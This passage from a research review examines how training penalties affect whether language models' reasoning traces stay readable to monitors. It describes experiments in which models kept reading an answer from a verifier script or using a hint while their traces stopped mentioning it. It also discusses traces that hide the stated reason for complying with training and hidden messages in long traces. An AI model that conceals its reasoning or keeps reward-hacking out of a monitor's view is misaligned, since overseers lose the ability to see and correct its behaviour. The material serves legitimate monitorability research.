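The researchers tested both remedies in three environments and averaged each result over ten runs. In the first, Qwen3-8B had to submit the answer to a reasoning task by running a Python script. The accepted answer was randomised, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it from the script. Some runs penalised outputs that contained the word "verifier", the researchers' name for the script, and others used a language model to penalise outputs that talked about reading it. Under either penalty, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its traces mentioned reading the script less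 often. Combining the two remedies eliminated this drop and kept the reward high.

In the second environment, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The penalty applied when the output contained the fully expanded derivative, and training removed the expansion from the trace as well. The two remedies together restored most of it at the same reward. This shows that a penalty on the output can change the method a model uses in its trace. It isn't a case of concealment, because the model could factor the derivative with the product rule and never write the expansion.

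The third environment was a version of the hint test. The researchers randomised the right answers and gave Qwen3-4B each one in a hint, so it could earn a high reward only by using the hint. When they penalised outputs that mentioned the hint, the traces also mentioned it much less often, although the model went on using it. Each remedy alone preserved the mentions but lowered the reward, and combining the remedies preserved the mentions but reduced the reward almost to zero. The remedies improved both monitorability and task performance in only two of the three environments, although the paper's abstract presents them as improving both.

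These experiments compared runs with and without the penalty, so they are good evidence that spillover can happen, but weaker evidence about how often it does. In the first and third environments, the model had to do what it was penalised for mentioning, whereas in ordinary training a model can often avoid a penalty by changing its behaviour. The missing text also described simple acts, such as reading an answer from a file or a hint, that the model could do without writing about them. Spillover should be weaker when the task depends on the written reasoning, because leaving it out would also reduce the task reward.

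Adding an output penalty of size $\lambda$ to the earlier inequality makes it possible to compare the two pressures. A passage pays for itself when

$$p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}} > \beta k + \lambda\,\Delta s,$$

where $\Delta s$ is how much the passage raises the chance that the output triggers the penalty. In the file example, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\Delta s$ is 0.6, so mentioning the file costs 0.6. A 200-token passage costs 0.02 at the token price used above. The output penalty is therefore thirty times as strong in this example, and it acts only on the text that a monitor would most want to read.

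This could matter more than length for a model that deliberates about its training. Developers may well penalise answers in which a model tells a user that it is complying only because of its training. By the mechanism above, such a penalty could make the same remark rarer in the trace while compliance still depended on the deliberation. A length penalty is less able to do that, because a passage that still produces compliance usually earns far more reward than the penalty on its tokens takes away.

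### The pressures compared

Outcome reward puts no direct pressure on the content of a trace, but it doesn't guarantee readable traces either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied training with automatically checked answers and found that monitorability improved with some training data but not with others. The gains accompanied more concentrated output probabilities and more attention to the prompt, but not a stronger dependence of the answer on the trace. The rise in monitorability that OpenAI saw early in two of its runs may also have depended on the training data.

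Researchers also disagree about whether a length penalty would encourage hidden messages. A model that has to be brief must be selective about its words, and it might learn to select them for how they look to a monitor. But a long trace has more room for a hidden message, because each word needs to carry only a little of it.

The table covers the pressures supported by at least an argument. "Content" means what the trace shows about how the model reached its answer.

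| Pressure | Effect on length | Effect on content | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | Grows or shrinks, depending on the starting model and the task | Idle text can remain; monitorability improves with some training data | Strong for length, moderate for content |
| Length normalisation | Favours long failures and short successes | Unknown | Strong for length |
| KL penalty summed over tokens | Can shorten responses | Should keep wording closer to the original model's | Weak: one collapsed run, with an uncertain cause |
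| Moderate length penalty | Shortens, most of all on easy questions | Less backtracking; studies disagree about whether traces become more faithful | Strong for length, mixed for content |
| Very tight token budget | Shortens drastically | Traces more often hide the influence of misleading medical cues | Moderate: three small models, no copy trained without length pressure |
| Bonus for direct responses | Empties many traces | Reasoning can move into the answer | Strong for length, moderate for content |
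| Penalty on what the trace mentions | Lengthened it in one experiment | The model can misbehave without describing it | Moderate: a direct demonstration by OpenAI |
| Penalty on what the output mentions | Not established | The trace can omit behaviour that continues | Moderate: repeated runs with comparisons, but small models and artificial tasks |
| Length penalty on reasoning about training | Should shorten the passage, then remove it | Should remove the stated reason for complying once compliance is direct | Argument only |
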